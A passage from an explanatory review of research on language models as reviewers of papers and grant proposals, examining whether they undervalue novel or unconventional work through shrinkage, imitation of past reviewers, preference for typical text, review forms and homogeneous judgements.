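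When asked directly, Deep Research did about as well as people do on a comparable task. Bao and colleagues found that two conference reviewers agree 61.0% of the time on which of two papers is better, although those reviewers were judging whole papers rather than the novelty of a hypothesis. The judges also changed their answers to the direct comparisons when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning. Standard formulas for novelty, such as one that measures how far an idea's wording is from the background text, did little better than chance. A model that the team trained on the scientists' ratings did better than all of them.

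### How much do scientists value novelty?

In the same survey, scientists' willingness to adopt an idea rose most with its rated probability of being true. A one-point increase in that rating went with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to adopt, compared with 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Bao and colleagues compared each scientist's ratings of different ideas, so that a generous rater did not distort the result.

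The scientists therefore preferred more novel ideas when everything else was equal, which is seldom the case for unusual ideas. By these weights, an idea that seems one point less likely to be true must be about two and a half points more novel to be equally attractive. Biologists and medical researchers gave probability slightly more weight than social scientists did, and Bao and colleagues suggest this is because failed experiments are expensive in the life sciences.

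A scientist may think an idea is good and still decline to work on it, because they could lose a year's work if it fails. A funder with a hundred projects can accept many failures if a few succeed. If the funder trained an automated reviewer on scientists' personal choices, the reviewer would learn a level of caution that suits scientists better than funders.

Models that nobody has trained this way may have a similar bias towards conventional ideas. Of the qualities Bao and colleagues tested, the automated judges agreed most closely with the scientists on how likely an idea was to be true. If a model's overall score draws on its estimates of both probability and novelty, the more accurate probability estimate will favour conventional ideas, and the less accurate novelty estimate will do little to offset this.

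### Picking a winner and giving a score

Two years earlier, researchers had noticed the difference between scoring and comparing. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) wanted a model to choose the best of thousands of ideas that another model had generated. As a test, they turned 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions about language models into short proposals and had models predict which submissions had been accepted.

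The models were poorly calibrated when they predicted scores or decisions directly. They did better when given one accepted and one rejected paper and asked to pick the accepted one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 63.5% and GPT-4o 61.1%. ICLR had published its decisions before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, so that model's training data may have included some of them.

The team then had Claude rank its generated ideas in a tournament. Each idea faced others with a similar number of wins, and after five rounds the ideas with the most wins went to human reviewers. As a check, one of the researchers also chose 49 ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were among the 49 that the tournament had chosen. Si and colleagues concluded that models could not yet serve as reliable evaluators. These are old models, and the study is mainly of interest as early evidence that a judge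 can be reasonably good at one form of the task and bad at another.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two skills, but with a newer model and real proposals. Thirty-five student teams, some working with an AI system and others without one, wrote 70 one-page proposals on language technology and machine learning. Human reviewers and several models scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and ranked those that addressed the same question.

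GPT-4.1's scores were the closest to the human scores, but its rankings still disagreed with the human rankings. Ranking matters more to a funder, who can correct scores that are uniformly too high but can't recover the right order from a wrong ranking.

GPT-4.1 also gave higher scores to proposals that teams had written with AI than to those written without it, although human reviewers rated the two groups almost equally. The favouritism that Sharma and colleagues found at ICLR largely disappeared once they allowed for the quality of the papers, but the human ratings make quality a less likely explanation here. However, teams with and without AI addressed the same question in only one of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1 may have rated some questions more highly than the human reviewers did. The gap was largest for "broad applicability", a criterion that can count against an unusual proposal whoever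 wrote it, since a close study of one case isn't meant to apply broadly.

### Are a model's strangest ideas any good?

An automated research system that drops its oddest ideas would lose little if those ideas were bad. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that such ideas often are bad. Their paper, *IdeaTaste*, tests models as proposers of ideas rather than as judges. They gave six models the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with what researchers in those fields published from January to August 2026.

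The comparison covered both the papers each proposal cited and its ideas, including the problem, approach and research plan. Even human papers rarely match each other closely, so the team used the overlap among the 2026 papers as its standard. The models' proposals reached about 26% of that level for citations and 18% for ideas. They often arrived at the same problems and motivations as human researchers, but much less often at the same methods.

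A low match could mean the models had found good directions people had missed. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and human papers without knowing which was which. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the worst reviews. The researchers conclude that these ideas were weaker rather than overlooked.

That is probably true of most of them, but the test is partly circular. The experts also judged ideas by how likely they seemed to succeed, and experts who undervalue unfamiliar ideas would produce the same result. The test also provides little evidence about unusual ideas from people, who may have reasons for departing from the usual approach that a model lacks. The experts rated the models' proposals closest to human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success, so a judge swayed by presentation would overrate them.

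Some unusual ideas are never scored because models don't propose them. Bao and colleagues found that all of their models were less likely than human scientists to propose that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. A system that generates its own ideas will therefore seldom suggest that a widely assumed link does not exist, even if it would score that suggestion fairly.

### Novel grant proposals

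The best evidence that people mark down novel proposals is a 2016 experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. Funders usually choose reviewers to suit each proposal, so an unusual proposal may score low because of its novelty or because of the kind of reviewer chosen for it. Boudreau and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning evaluators to proposals at random. According to Liu and colleagues, highly novel proposals received lower scores, and the distance between a proposal and the evaluator's expertise also affected the score.

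*Generative AI bias against scientific novelty* (Diogo Machado, *Scientometrics*, 2026) compared human evaluators with GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues report that the study covered 139 Austrian grant proposals. The human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that humans had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not.

Machado's study is the closest thing to a direct answer for language models, but it is easy to read too much into it. Machado subtitled it "a cautionary tale from a small-sample evaluation". The humans showed a clear preference and GPT-4o did not, but this does not by itself show that the two differ. With 139 proposals, the correlation between novelty and a judge's scores has a margin of error of about 0.17. A human correlation and a model's would need to differ by about 0.2 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and yes-or-no selections carry less information than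 scores.

The measure of novelty also favours the humans. If the people who rated novelty also selected the proposals, or shared the selectors' tastes, some of the link between novelty and human selection would come from their general enthusiasm for certain proposals. GPT-4o's choices did not reflect that enthusiasm, so they would have been less closely linked to the novelty ratings even if it had recognised original work equally well. GPT-4o is also two years old and performs poorly in most of the studies of papers described above.

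Human evaluators penalised high novelty in Boudreau's study but rewarded it in Machado's. Both findings could be right if evaluators like some novelty but not a lot, or if the difference comes from the funder's instructions, since reviewers will presumably reward originality more when a call for proposals asks for it. The disagreement matters for judging the model, because a reviewer that ignores novelty is worse for unusual proposals than one that rewards it, but better than one that penalises it.

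Another Austrian source suggests that the usual human process does hold unusual work back. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme gives small grants to high-risk research that conventional schemes are unlikely to support. Reviewers do not see who the applicants are, and a lottery decides among some of the proposals that meet a quality threshold. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program*, found that unconventional combinations of fields counted for more under the lottery and past citations counted for less. Because a lottery selects at random, it most likely removed a disadvantage rather than favouring unusual work. However, the fund commissioned the evaluation, and this part relies on statistical comparisons rather than an experiment.

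### How well do models score real applications?

Unsuccessful grant proposals are usually confidential, so few researchers have been able to test models on them. UK Research and Innovation, which oversees most government research funding in Britain, gave Thelwall and colleagues access to 2,267 applications from 2023, about half in engineering and physical sciences and the rest in social science. The applications had to stay on a secure computer without internet access, so the team used only models that could run on it. The best of these was Google's Gemma 3 27B.

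Gemma scored each application ten times with slightly different prompts. Its average correlation with individual human reviewers was 0.19, a little lower than the reviewers' correlation of 0.24 with each other. The average of Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the average of the reviewers' scores, but comparing that with 0.24 is less fair because, as with papers, averages contain less noise.

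Gemma agreed much less with the panels that make the final recommendations. It had a correlation of 0.14 with individual panel members, who had a correlation of 0.38 with each other. Panel members probably agreed more partly because they had read the same reviewers' reports, which Gemma did not have. Gemma also had only two sections of each application, so the results may understate what a model could do with the full application.

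The model's scores were again higher than the human ones and less spread out. In one engineering call, reviewers gave an average of 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's average was 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Averaging ten scores narrows the spread, but the other models showed the same pattern. Thelwall and colleagues estimate that Gemma would agree 57% to 61% of the time with the reviewers about which of two applications is better.

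An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026), hints at what such models respond to. It tested several models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with expert scores. Gemma had the highest correlation, 0.33, when given only the title and summary. Its correlation fell to 0.24 when it was given the full text, which describes the methods.

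With 142 applications, that drop could be due to chance. But a model that does as well from a summary as from the full proposal can't be relying much on the details of the design. Sandström and Thelwall suggest that models may recognise topics or methods that experts in a field tend to value. If so, they would judge ordinary applications reasonably well but could judge a good proposal poorly when nobody yet values its topic.

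The scoring instructions can themselves create bias. The Swedish scale reserved the top mark for a research question that was "clear and original", but gave 1 out of 4 to a question that was not in line with the current research frontier. A model that followed the scale would have had to decide which of these descriptions fit an unfamiliar question.

Neither study measured how novel the applications were. Thelwall and colleagues suspect that human experts would be more open to proposals on emerging problems, such as a new virus, but they did not test this.

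### Screening before peer review

At least one funder has let a model influence which applications receive a full review. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, which distributes €145 million a year for research, used a specially trained model to screen out about one in six applications to one of its biomedical calls, according to Science|Business' *Risks and benefits AI screening research grant proposals*. In the foundation's own account, Carbonell Cortés, López-Verdeguer and colleagues describe the aim as detecting "immature" proposals and suggesting to a human overseer that they be removed.

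Sandström and Thelwall explain that the applications with the lowest scores go to two human experts for a quick review. If both experts also find an application weak, the foundation rejects it without the usual three detailed reviews. Otherwise it stays in the competition. This slightly reduced the number of reviews needed.

This design is much safer than the one at Agents4Science, where papers that scored too low never reached a human expert. How much safer depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose the model and each of the two experts would wrongly dismiss 30% of good but unusual proposals. All three would dismiss only 2.7% of these proposals if their mistakes were independent, but the foundation would lose the full 30% if they all dismissed the same ones. Boudreau's experiment gives some reason to expect shared mistakes, and experts who know that a model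 has flagged an application may also read it less generously.

Pressure to screen applications is likely to grow. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* reports a warning by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon in *Nature* that reviewers could soon face huge numbers of high-quality applications and have to make largely arbitrary choices between them. Applications written with a model's help tend to be less distinctive, according to Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), so an unusual proposal might stand out more among them, though that might not help it.

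### Flawed designs that models approve

Most models also rate ideas too highly unless they are given a strict prompt. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* to test whether models can reject a flawed research design before anyone spends money on it. They started with 35,209 ICLR submissions and kept those whose reviewers clearly agreed that the work was sound or unsound. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, staying close to the original wording and leaving out the results. This produced 641 proposals labelled sound and 458 labelled unsound.

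Twelve models judged the proposals twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a strict prompt that told them to assume a proposal was unsound unless the idea and the design were clearly strong and well justified. The table shows the share of proposals they approved.

| Model | Unsound, ordinary prompt | Sound, ordinary prompt | Unsound, strict prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
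| Average of 12 models | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |

On average, the strict prompt made the models harsher but not more discerning. They approved sound proposals more often than unsound ones by 17.8 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and by 16.3 points with the strict one. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6's gap grew from 25 to 39 points with the strict prompt, while GPT-5.4, which had the best result with the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal.

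The labels probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. ICLR's reviewers had seen the whole paper, so they may have called a paper unsound because a good plan was carried out badly. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved an average of 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound.

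With an ordinary prompt, the models approve nearly everything, so a sound but unusual design is in little danger. The risk rises when a funder or an automated research system makes the prompt stricter to keep out bad ideas. The average model then rejects almost two thirds of the sound proposals and approves only those that seem "clearly strong and well-justified". An unusual design may well be among the first rejected, because it has to supply justification that a familiar design can take from earlier studies. This is a guess until someone sorts the rejected proposals by how unusual they were.

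## Why might a model misjudge work unlike what it was trained on?

At least five mechanisms could make a language model misjudge unusual work. Some would lower the score of every unusual paper, while others would lower the scores of good ones and raise the scores of bad ones. No known study has tested any of these mechanisms on unconventional papers, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as rating writing, judging short stories and checking answers to math problems.

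### Falling back on the average

When a reviewer can't tell how good a paper is, a guess near the average is usually the safest. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and its simplest form is:

score = *w* × signal + (1 − *w*) × average

The signal is how good the paper seems when judged on its own, and *w* is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the reviewer gives that signal. Suppose the average paper deserves a score of 5 out of 10, and a model uses a weight of 0.8 for familiar work and 0.3 for unfamiliar work.

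| What the paper is worth | Score if familiar (*w* = 0.8) | Score if unfamiliar (*w* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

Unfamiliarity lowers the good paper's score by 1.5 points and raises the bad one's by the same amount. With a passing score of 6, the model would reject an excellent paper without identifying any flaw in it. The two unfamiliar papers would also be only 1.8 points apart, compared with 4.8 for the familiar pair.

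The best weight to give a reviewer's reading of a paper, meaning the one that minimises the average squared error, depends on how reliable the reading is. Suppose the quality of papers has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the reading is typically off by 1 point, the best weight is 2² / (2² + 1²), or 0.8. If it is typically off by 3 points, the best weight is 2² / (2² + 3²), or about 0.3. A model that pulls its scores for strange papers towards the middle may therefore be giving each one the most accurate score it can. But conference organisers want to find the best papers, and these cautious scores make excellent strange papers harder to identify.

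Language models behave this way on some simple tasks. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) had nine models estimate lengths, positions, distances and durations, and fitted the same kind of weighted average to their answers. When Llama 4 Maverick estimated the ratio of two lines, its answers drifted towards the middle of the range, as people's do. The researchers also blurred images or supplied more context, and checked whether the models then relied more on their prior expectations. More accurate models generally showed stronger signs of doing so. However, the models could see earlier examples from the same session, which gave them a clear range on which to base their expectations. A model may also not notice that it has misunderstood an unorthodox argument, whereas a blurred image is obviously unreliable.

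Shrinkage can also happen in a cruder way, without the model estimating its uncertainty. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested small networks on eight datasets, almost all of them images. As the inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions moved towards a constant, which was close to the best single answer a network could give without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker activity inside the network, so the fixed values it had learned in training dominated the output. There were exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

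Some networks do the opposite and give more extreme answers as inputs become stranger. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that the drift towards a constant is in some ways more dangerous, because a plausible answer in the middle of the range arouses less suspicion. This would be a problem in reviewing, where a 5 for a misunderstood paper looks the same as a 5 for a mediocre one. But each network Kang and colleagues studied had learned a single prediction task. A language model prompted to review papers may have no comparable constant, and even a very strange paper consists mostly of ordinary words.

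Scores from language models bunch together, as they did for the research ideas that Bao and colleagues collected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured this for ratings of writing on traits such as grammar and cohesion. When the human label rose by one level, the automated judges' ratings rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level on average. The same calculation between two human raters gave 0.50, so noisy human ratings explain much of the shortfall from a full level, but probably not all of it.

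Shrinkage would hurt unusual work in particular only if the model used a lower weight for unfamiliar papers than for familiar ones, and nobody seems to have measured that for reviews. If a model used a weight of 0.4 for every paper, its scores would bunch together but the papers would stay in the same order, and the organisers could correct for this by moving the passing score.

### Copying past reviewers

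A model trained to match past reviews will also learn the reviewers' dislikes, because the data doesn't mark which low scores were mistakes. If reviewers tended to give papers without experiments a 4, training rewards the model for giving such papers a 4 too.

Training can teach a model the tastes of the people whose ratings it learns from. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on scientists' ratings to predict which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher. On new pairs, the biology version identified the more novel idea 69% of the time and the social science version 64%. The best general-purpose reward model they tested (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) was right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. With enough data, versions trained on a single field did slightly better than one trained on all the fields, which suggests that they learned some tastes specific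 to their field. The trained model may also have learned to favour conventional ideas, but Bao and colleagues did not check this.

A model trained on human reviewers' scores could be even more biased than the reviewers. Human scores reflect obvious features, such as an odd format, and less obvious ones, such as a clever argument that only a specialist would appreciate. A model may learn the obvious features much more easily. Its scores would then depend more on format than the human scores did, even if no individual reviewer cared much about format.

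Copying people's preferences also tends to erase minority opinions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that training on the preferences of people with different standards amounts to a Borda count, an election method that gives an option a point for each rival it beats on each ballot. With two papers, this is a majority vote. Three reviewers who slightly prefer the conventional paper would outvote two who think the unusual one is the best they have ever read, and collecting more ballots from the same population wouldn't change that.

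If imitation is the cause, a model's bias should depend on whose reviews it learned from. A model trained on reviews from a workshop that welcomes negative results should rate such results favourably. If Huang is right that ICLR's reviewers neither rewarded nor penalised disruptive papers, a model that imitates them accurately shouldn't either. Imitation is probably weaker in general-purpose models that are given only a prompt, although their training text may well include some of ICLR's public reviews.

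### A taste for typical text

Most general-purpose models go through preference training, in which people compare or rate answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people preferred. If people prefer familiar wording, the model may learn to write it and perhaps also to give it higher scores as a reviewer.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured this preference in human ratings. They modelled the rating as:

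rating = true quality + α × typicality + noise

Typicality here is the log-probability that a base model (one trained only to continue text) gives to an answer, so more predictable answers count as more typical. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher rating. The team compared helpfulness ratings within 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of about 0.07.

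People found predictable answers more helpful even when they were no more correct. Some of this preference may be good judgement, because predictable answers can also be clearer or better organised, which correctness ratings don't measure. The estimate of α probably reflects both a bias towards familiar text and a reasonable preference for clear text.

In theory, even a small preference of this kind narrows what a model writes. Zhang and colleagues show that training raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, where β measures how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. If that power is 2, an answer that was twice as likely as an equally good rival becomes four times as likely. In practice, however, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' outputs are too varied.

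A model that writes more predictably might not prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* using two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of their training. The model from each stage wrote very short stories from ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They measured how well a base model could predict each story's words and checked whether the judges favoured the more predictable story, allowing for length.

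Training made the models' stories more predictable but had little measured effect on their preference for predictable stories when judging. As measured by a base model from the other family, stories from the trained stages were 7% to 9% less surprising per token (a word or part of a word) for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less surprising for Zephyr. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, according to the best estimates. Because the test used only ten prompts, the true growth could have been as large as 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

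OLMo-2's judge already favoured predictable stories before preference training, by about 2.5 points on an average pair, and the data can't rule out that this bias doubled during that training. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite studies which found that finished models favour predictable or AI-typical writing. The bias may therefore be real but come from the original training on ordinary text, with preference training adding little.

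In the same experiment, when asked which story was more *creative*, the trained judges could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order. One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Larger models would probably pass this test, but the result is a reason to check that a model's "originality" score measures originality before relying on it.

Even if a judge prefers typical text, this might do little harm to an unusual idea in ordinary prose. Suppose a paper has 10,000 tokens and its surprising claim makes 100 of them less predictable, by 3 units each on the scale that Nik Khah and Bahreini used. The paper's average unpredictability rises by only 0.03 units. At the preference they measured for the final OLMo-2 judge, this would lower the paper's chance of winning a comparison by about 0.2 percentage points. Unfamiliar vocabulary throughout the paper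 might raise the average by 0.3 units and lower the chance by about 2 points. These figures are only illustrative, because the preference was measured on short stories, not research papers. But they suggest that a preference for typical text would mainly hurt papers with an unusual form or another field's terminology, and would hardly affect those with an unusual conclusion.

Layout may matter more than wording. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models that predict or stand in for human preferences chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. It traced such biases partly to the models' training data. A philosophical essay without lists or many headings could therefore be rated lower, whatever it argued.

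### Forms that assume a standard paper

A review form can penalise unusual work even if the model has no bias of its own. Suppose a form averages four scores out of 10, for soundness, originality, experiments and comparisons with other methods. A theoretical paper that earns 8 for the first two and 3 for the others would get 5.5. If the form allowed "not applicable" for the last two, the same paper would get 8. An experienced human reviewer might ignore the questions that don't fit, but a model that has to enter a number in every field may give the paper low scores on them.

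A low score on one question can also pull down the scores on others, an effect known as halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. When a model gave several scores in one response, they partly reflected a common impression of the essay, and asking for each score separately halved the effect in one test. So a reviewer that gives a paper a low score for odd presentation might also mark down its soundness. Sunkavalli found no good evidence that the models were more prone to this than trained human graders, so keeping human reviewers would not avoid the problem.

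The wording of a review form can also change which models look strict. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the marking instructions, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. This shows that wording affects scores in general. No known study has given the same model two review forms and checked whether one produces lower scores for unconventional papers, so the effect on those papers is an inference.

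### A literature with few failures

Journals publish far more successes than failures, and language models learn about science largely from published work. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that this gives models a distorted picture of how often research works and of what flawed research looks like.

The distortion in the literature is large. Lee cites a comparison in which 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Some of the difference may arise because researchers use Registered Reports for riskier questions. Lee also cites a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat the standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

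A model that has mostly read about successes may overestimate an ordinary proposal's chance of success, which would fit the high approval rates that Ho and colleagues found for unsound designs. It may also treat an honest negative result as a sign that something went wrong, because it has seen so few. Bao and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why models so rarely propose that two things are unrelated.

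Lee says the effect on reviewing is an untested hypothesis. One proposed experiment would test whether examples of past failures improve models' predictions of the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from their starting plans. The effect may be smaller than it would be if models were trained only on journals, because they are also trained on theses, forum posts and software bug reports, where people describe failures more freely, and ICLR publishes rejected papers along with the reasons for rejecting them.

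### How much accuracy falls on unfamiliar material

There is better evidence that trained evaluators become less accurate on material unlike their training data, whatever the cause. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to pick the correct answer to a question from a pair, using answers from older, weaker models. All the judges they trained on mathematics problems did worse when the answers came from newer, stronger models. Retraining on the newer answers improved accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, so unfamiliarity was part of the problem, though wrong answers from a stronger model may also be harder to spot.

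Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions they had seen in training. Both sets of questions came from the same collection, so switching to new questions was a small change compared with moving from a typical machine-learning paper to a case study.

Changes in wording can also lower a model's accuracy. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones. Since guessing would score 50%, the model lost about 30% of its advantage over chance. But random words also damage an answer, so some of the loss may not be due to unfamiliar style.

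A model that does well on one task can lose that advantage completely on another. Bao and colleagues tested a general-purpose reward model that was one of the three best on a standard test of reward models, and it scored 49% on novelty, 53% on feasibility and 55% on probability. The biology version of Qwen3-14B, after training on scientists' ratings, reached 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability.

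These figures don't transfer directly to reviewing. They come mostly from models trained specifically as judges, while most automated reviewers are general-purpose models with much broader training that are given a prompt. The mathematics questions also had known answers. More importantly, a fall in accuracy doesn't show a bias for or against unusual papers. A model that made more random mistakes on them would overrate as many as it underrated. But random mistakes can still hurt good work when places are scarce, because an excellent paper has much more to lose than to gain from a random change in its score.

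### Why a model might be kinder than people

Some features of language models, most obviously leniency, could help unusual work. Akella and colleagues suggest that their nine models gave weak papers high scores because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and please people. If a lenient model falls back on 7 instead of 5 when it is unsure, the unfamiliar paper worth 8 in the earlier example scores 7.3 and passes easily, while the one worth 2 scores 5.5.

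Leniency helps less when papers compete for a limited number of places. The same model would score a familiar paper worth 7.5 at 7.4, slightly above the better but unfamiliar one. Leniency also varies between models and can disappear in an update. Sunkavalli's graders differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, and every version change he tested shifted the scores, by up to 133 points.

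A language model's broad reading is probably a more useful advantage. A paper that applies the mathematics of epidemics to computer failures needs a reviewer who knows both subjects. A conference may have no such reviewer, but a language model has read about both. This would raise *w* in the formula for papers that combine fields. However, Kim and colleagues found that poor knowledge of a subfield's methods was one of the main causes of models' incorrect criticisms, so a model that has read widely may still not know the fields well enough to judge the combination.

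A model also has no grants or reputation at stake, whereas a human reviewer who has spent 20 years on a theory may resist a paper that makes it obsolete. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, more highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt ideas that models had generated, even though they did not rate those ideas as lower in quality. This is only weak evidence that established researchers resist rivals, because they may have had good reasons or simply disliked ideas from AI. A model could also learn the same bias from its training text, much of which established researchers wrote.

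### Which causes can the evidence separate?

The two causes differ most clearly in their effect on bad unusual papers, because shrinkage raises those papers' scores and a bias against unusual work lowers them. Both causes lower the scores of good unusual papers. Akella and colleagues found a negative correlation between model scores and disruption, but their sample seems to have contained few weak papers, so either cause could explain the result. Researchers could distinguish the two with a sample that included many unsound unconventional papers.

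The evidence is more useful on imitation. Akella and colleagues used general-purpose models and did not train them on the reviews, so special training to match reviewers can't explain that correlation. Such training could still worsen the bias in models trained that way.

Preference training is the only one of these causes that researchers have tested by comparing judges before and after it. They found that a large effect on taste was unlikely in two families of small models judging very short stories. The effect could be different in a large model reviewing a full paper.

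The effects of review forms are harder to separate from those of the shortage of published failures, because a paper that reports a failure often lacks the improvements and comparisons that a form calls for. A careful experiment on standard benchmarks that finds no effect would help separate them, because it fits the usual form but resembles little of the published literature. So would a purely theoretical paper with a positive result, which fits the form badly but reports a success. The penalty for hedging that Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured doesn't help, because a model could have learned it either from confident journal articles or from people's preferences for confident answers.

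## What happens to a field when one model's taste decides many cases?

A model's preferences matter more when many conferences or funders rely on the same model. Human reviewers have biases too, but a paper that one reviewer dislikes may later reach another who likes it. If one model judges every submission, an unusual paper gets the same objection each time, and authors have a strong reason to learn what the model scores highly. Researchers have found that automated reviews are more alike than human ones, and that grant proposals written with more help from language models are less distinctive. Nobody seems to have shown that automated reviewing has narrowed what a field studies.

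### Why an unusual paper needs reviewers who differ

Suppose three reviewers read an unusual paper, and each has a 20% chance of championing it. If they judge independently, the paper has about a 49% chance of getting at least one champion (1 − 0.8³). If they are copies of one model and always agree, the chance is 20%.

Whether this hurts the paper depends on how many champions it needs. The table also shows what happens if the authors submit the same paper to three conferences, with new reviewers each time or the same model at all three.

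| What the paper needs | Independent reviewers | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| One champion, at one conference | 49% | 20% |
| Two champions, at one conference | 10% | 20% |
| One champion, at any of three conferences | 87% | 20% |
| Two champions, at any of three conferences | 28% | 20% |

When a single conference decides by majority vote, an unusual paper has a better chance with copies of one model than with independent reviewers, because two independent reviewers will rarely both champion it. Independent reviewers are better for the paper if one enthusiastic reviewer can persuade an area chair. Over several conferences, they are better under either rule, because each submission is a new chance. Unusual work is therefore probably at greater risk when many venues adopt the same model than when one venue does.

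Real reviewers fall between these extremes. A model's scores vary somewhat from run to run, and human reviewers in the same field share teachers and follow the same fashions.

### How alike are automated reviews?

Baumann and colleagues measured this on the 60 ICLR papers from their laundering experiment, using reviews by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate model converted each review into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content and wording. They calculated the similarity of two reviews as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

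Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, and automated ones 0.882, which is 8.7% higher. Part of any review summarises the paper, so two reviews will be similar even if their criticisms differ. When the team compared only the weaknesses and questions, average similarity fell to 0.658 for human reviews and 0.835 for automated ones, so the gap grew to 27%.

Automated reviews of *different* papers were also more alike than human reviews were. The average similarity was 0.470 for human reviewers, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. Some of the similarity comes from stock phrases. Claude used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, and GPT-5.1 used "if not, can you comment on" for 13.3%.

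But every automated review in this test came from the same prompt, which required a fixed format. The team also compared real ICLR 2026 reviews of different papers, where reviewers presumably used various models and prompts. Reviews that Emi's software had classified as fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The difference was statistically significant in all 21 research areas, but it was small, and it shrank by about half when the team compared only reviews of similar length. In a sample of the AI-generated reviews, every stock phrase appeared in less than 1% of them.

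The shared prompt therefore probably explains much of the similarity in the simulation. This makes the result less worrying for reviewers who each consult a model in their own way, but running one system on every paper at a conference, as AAAI did, closely resembles the simulation.

Reviews with similar wording can still have different verdicts, so the scores matter too. The models' scores correlated with human scores about as closely as human reviewers' scores correlated with each other (0.15 and 0.14). But the scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude, which come from competing companies, correlated far more closely with each other (0.49).

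### Does agreement mean the models are right?

Baumann and colleagues think the correlation of 0.49 is more likely to come from shared bias than from skill at recognising quality, because developers train models on similar data. But accurate judges also agree with each other, and Baumann and colleagues point out that no accepted measure of a paper's true quality exists. Without one, it is hard to show that the models' agreement is a bias, and the claim that models are less biased than people is also weaker.

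The correlations themselves provide a rough check. Suppose all the reviewers, human and automated, were trying to measure the same quality and made unrelated errors. The correlation between the two models should then be:

*r*(GPT, Claude) = *r*(GPT, human) × *r*(Claude, human) / *r*(human, human)

With the figures from the 60 papers, this is 0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14, or about 0.2. The actual correlation was more than twice that, which suggests that the models respond to something that human reviewers don't. This could be a shared bias, such as one toward confident wording, or real strengths and flaws that people overlook, since about a quarter of the problems that models raised in the study by Kim and colleagues appeared in no human review. But with only 60 papers, the calculation is too imprecise to show whether there is any excess correlation to explain.

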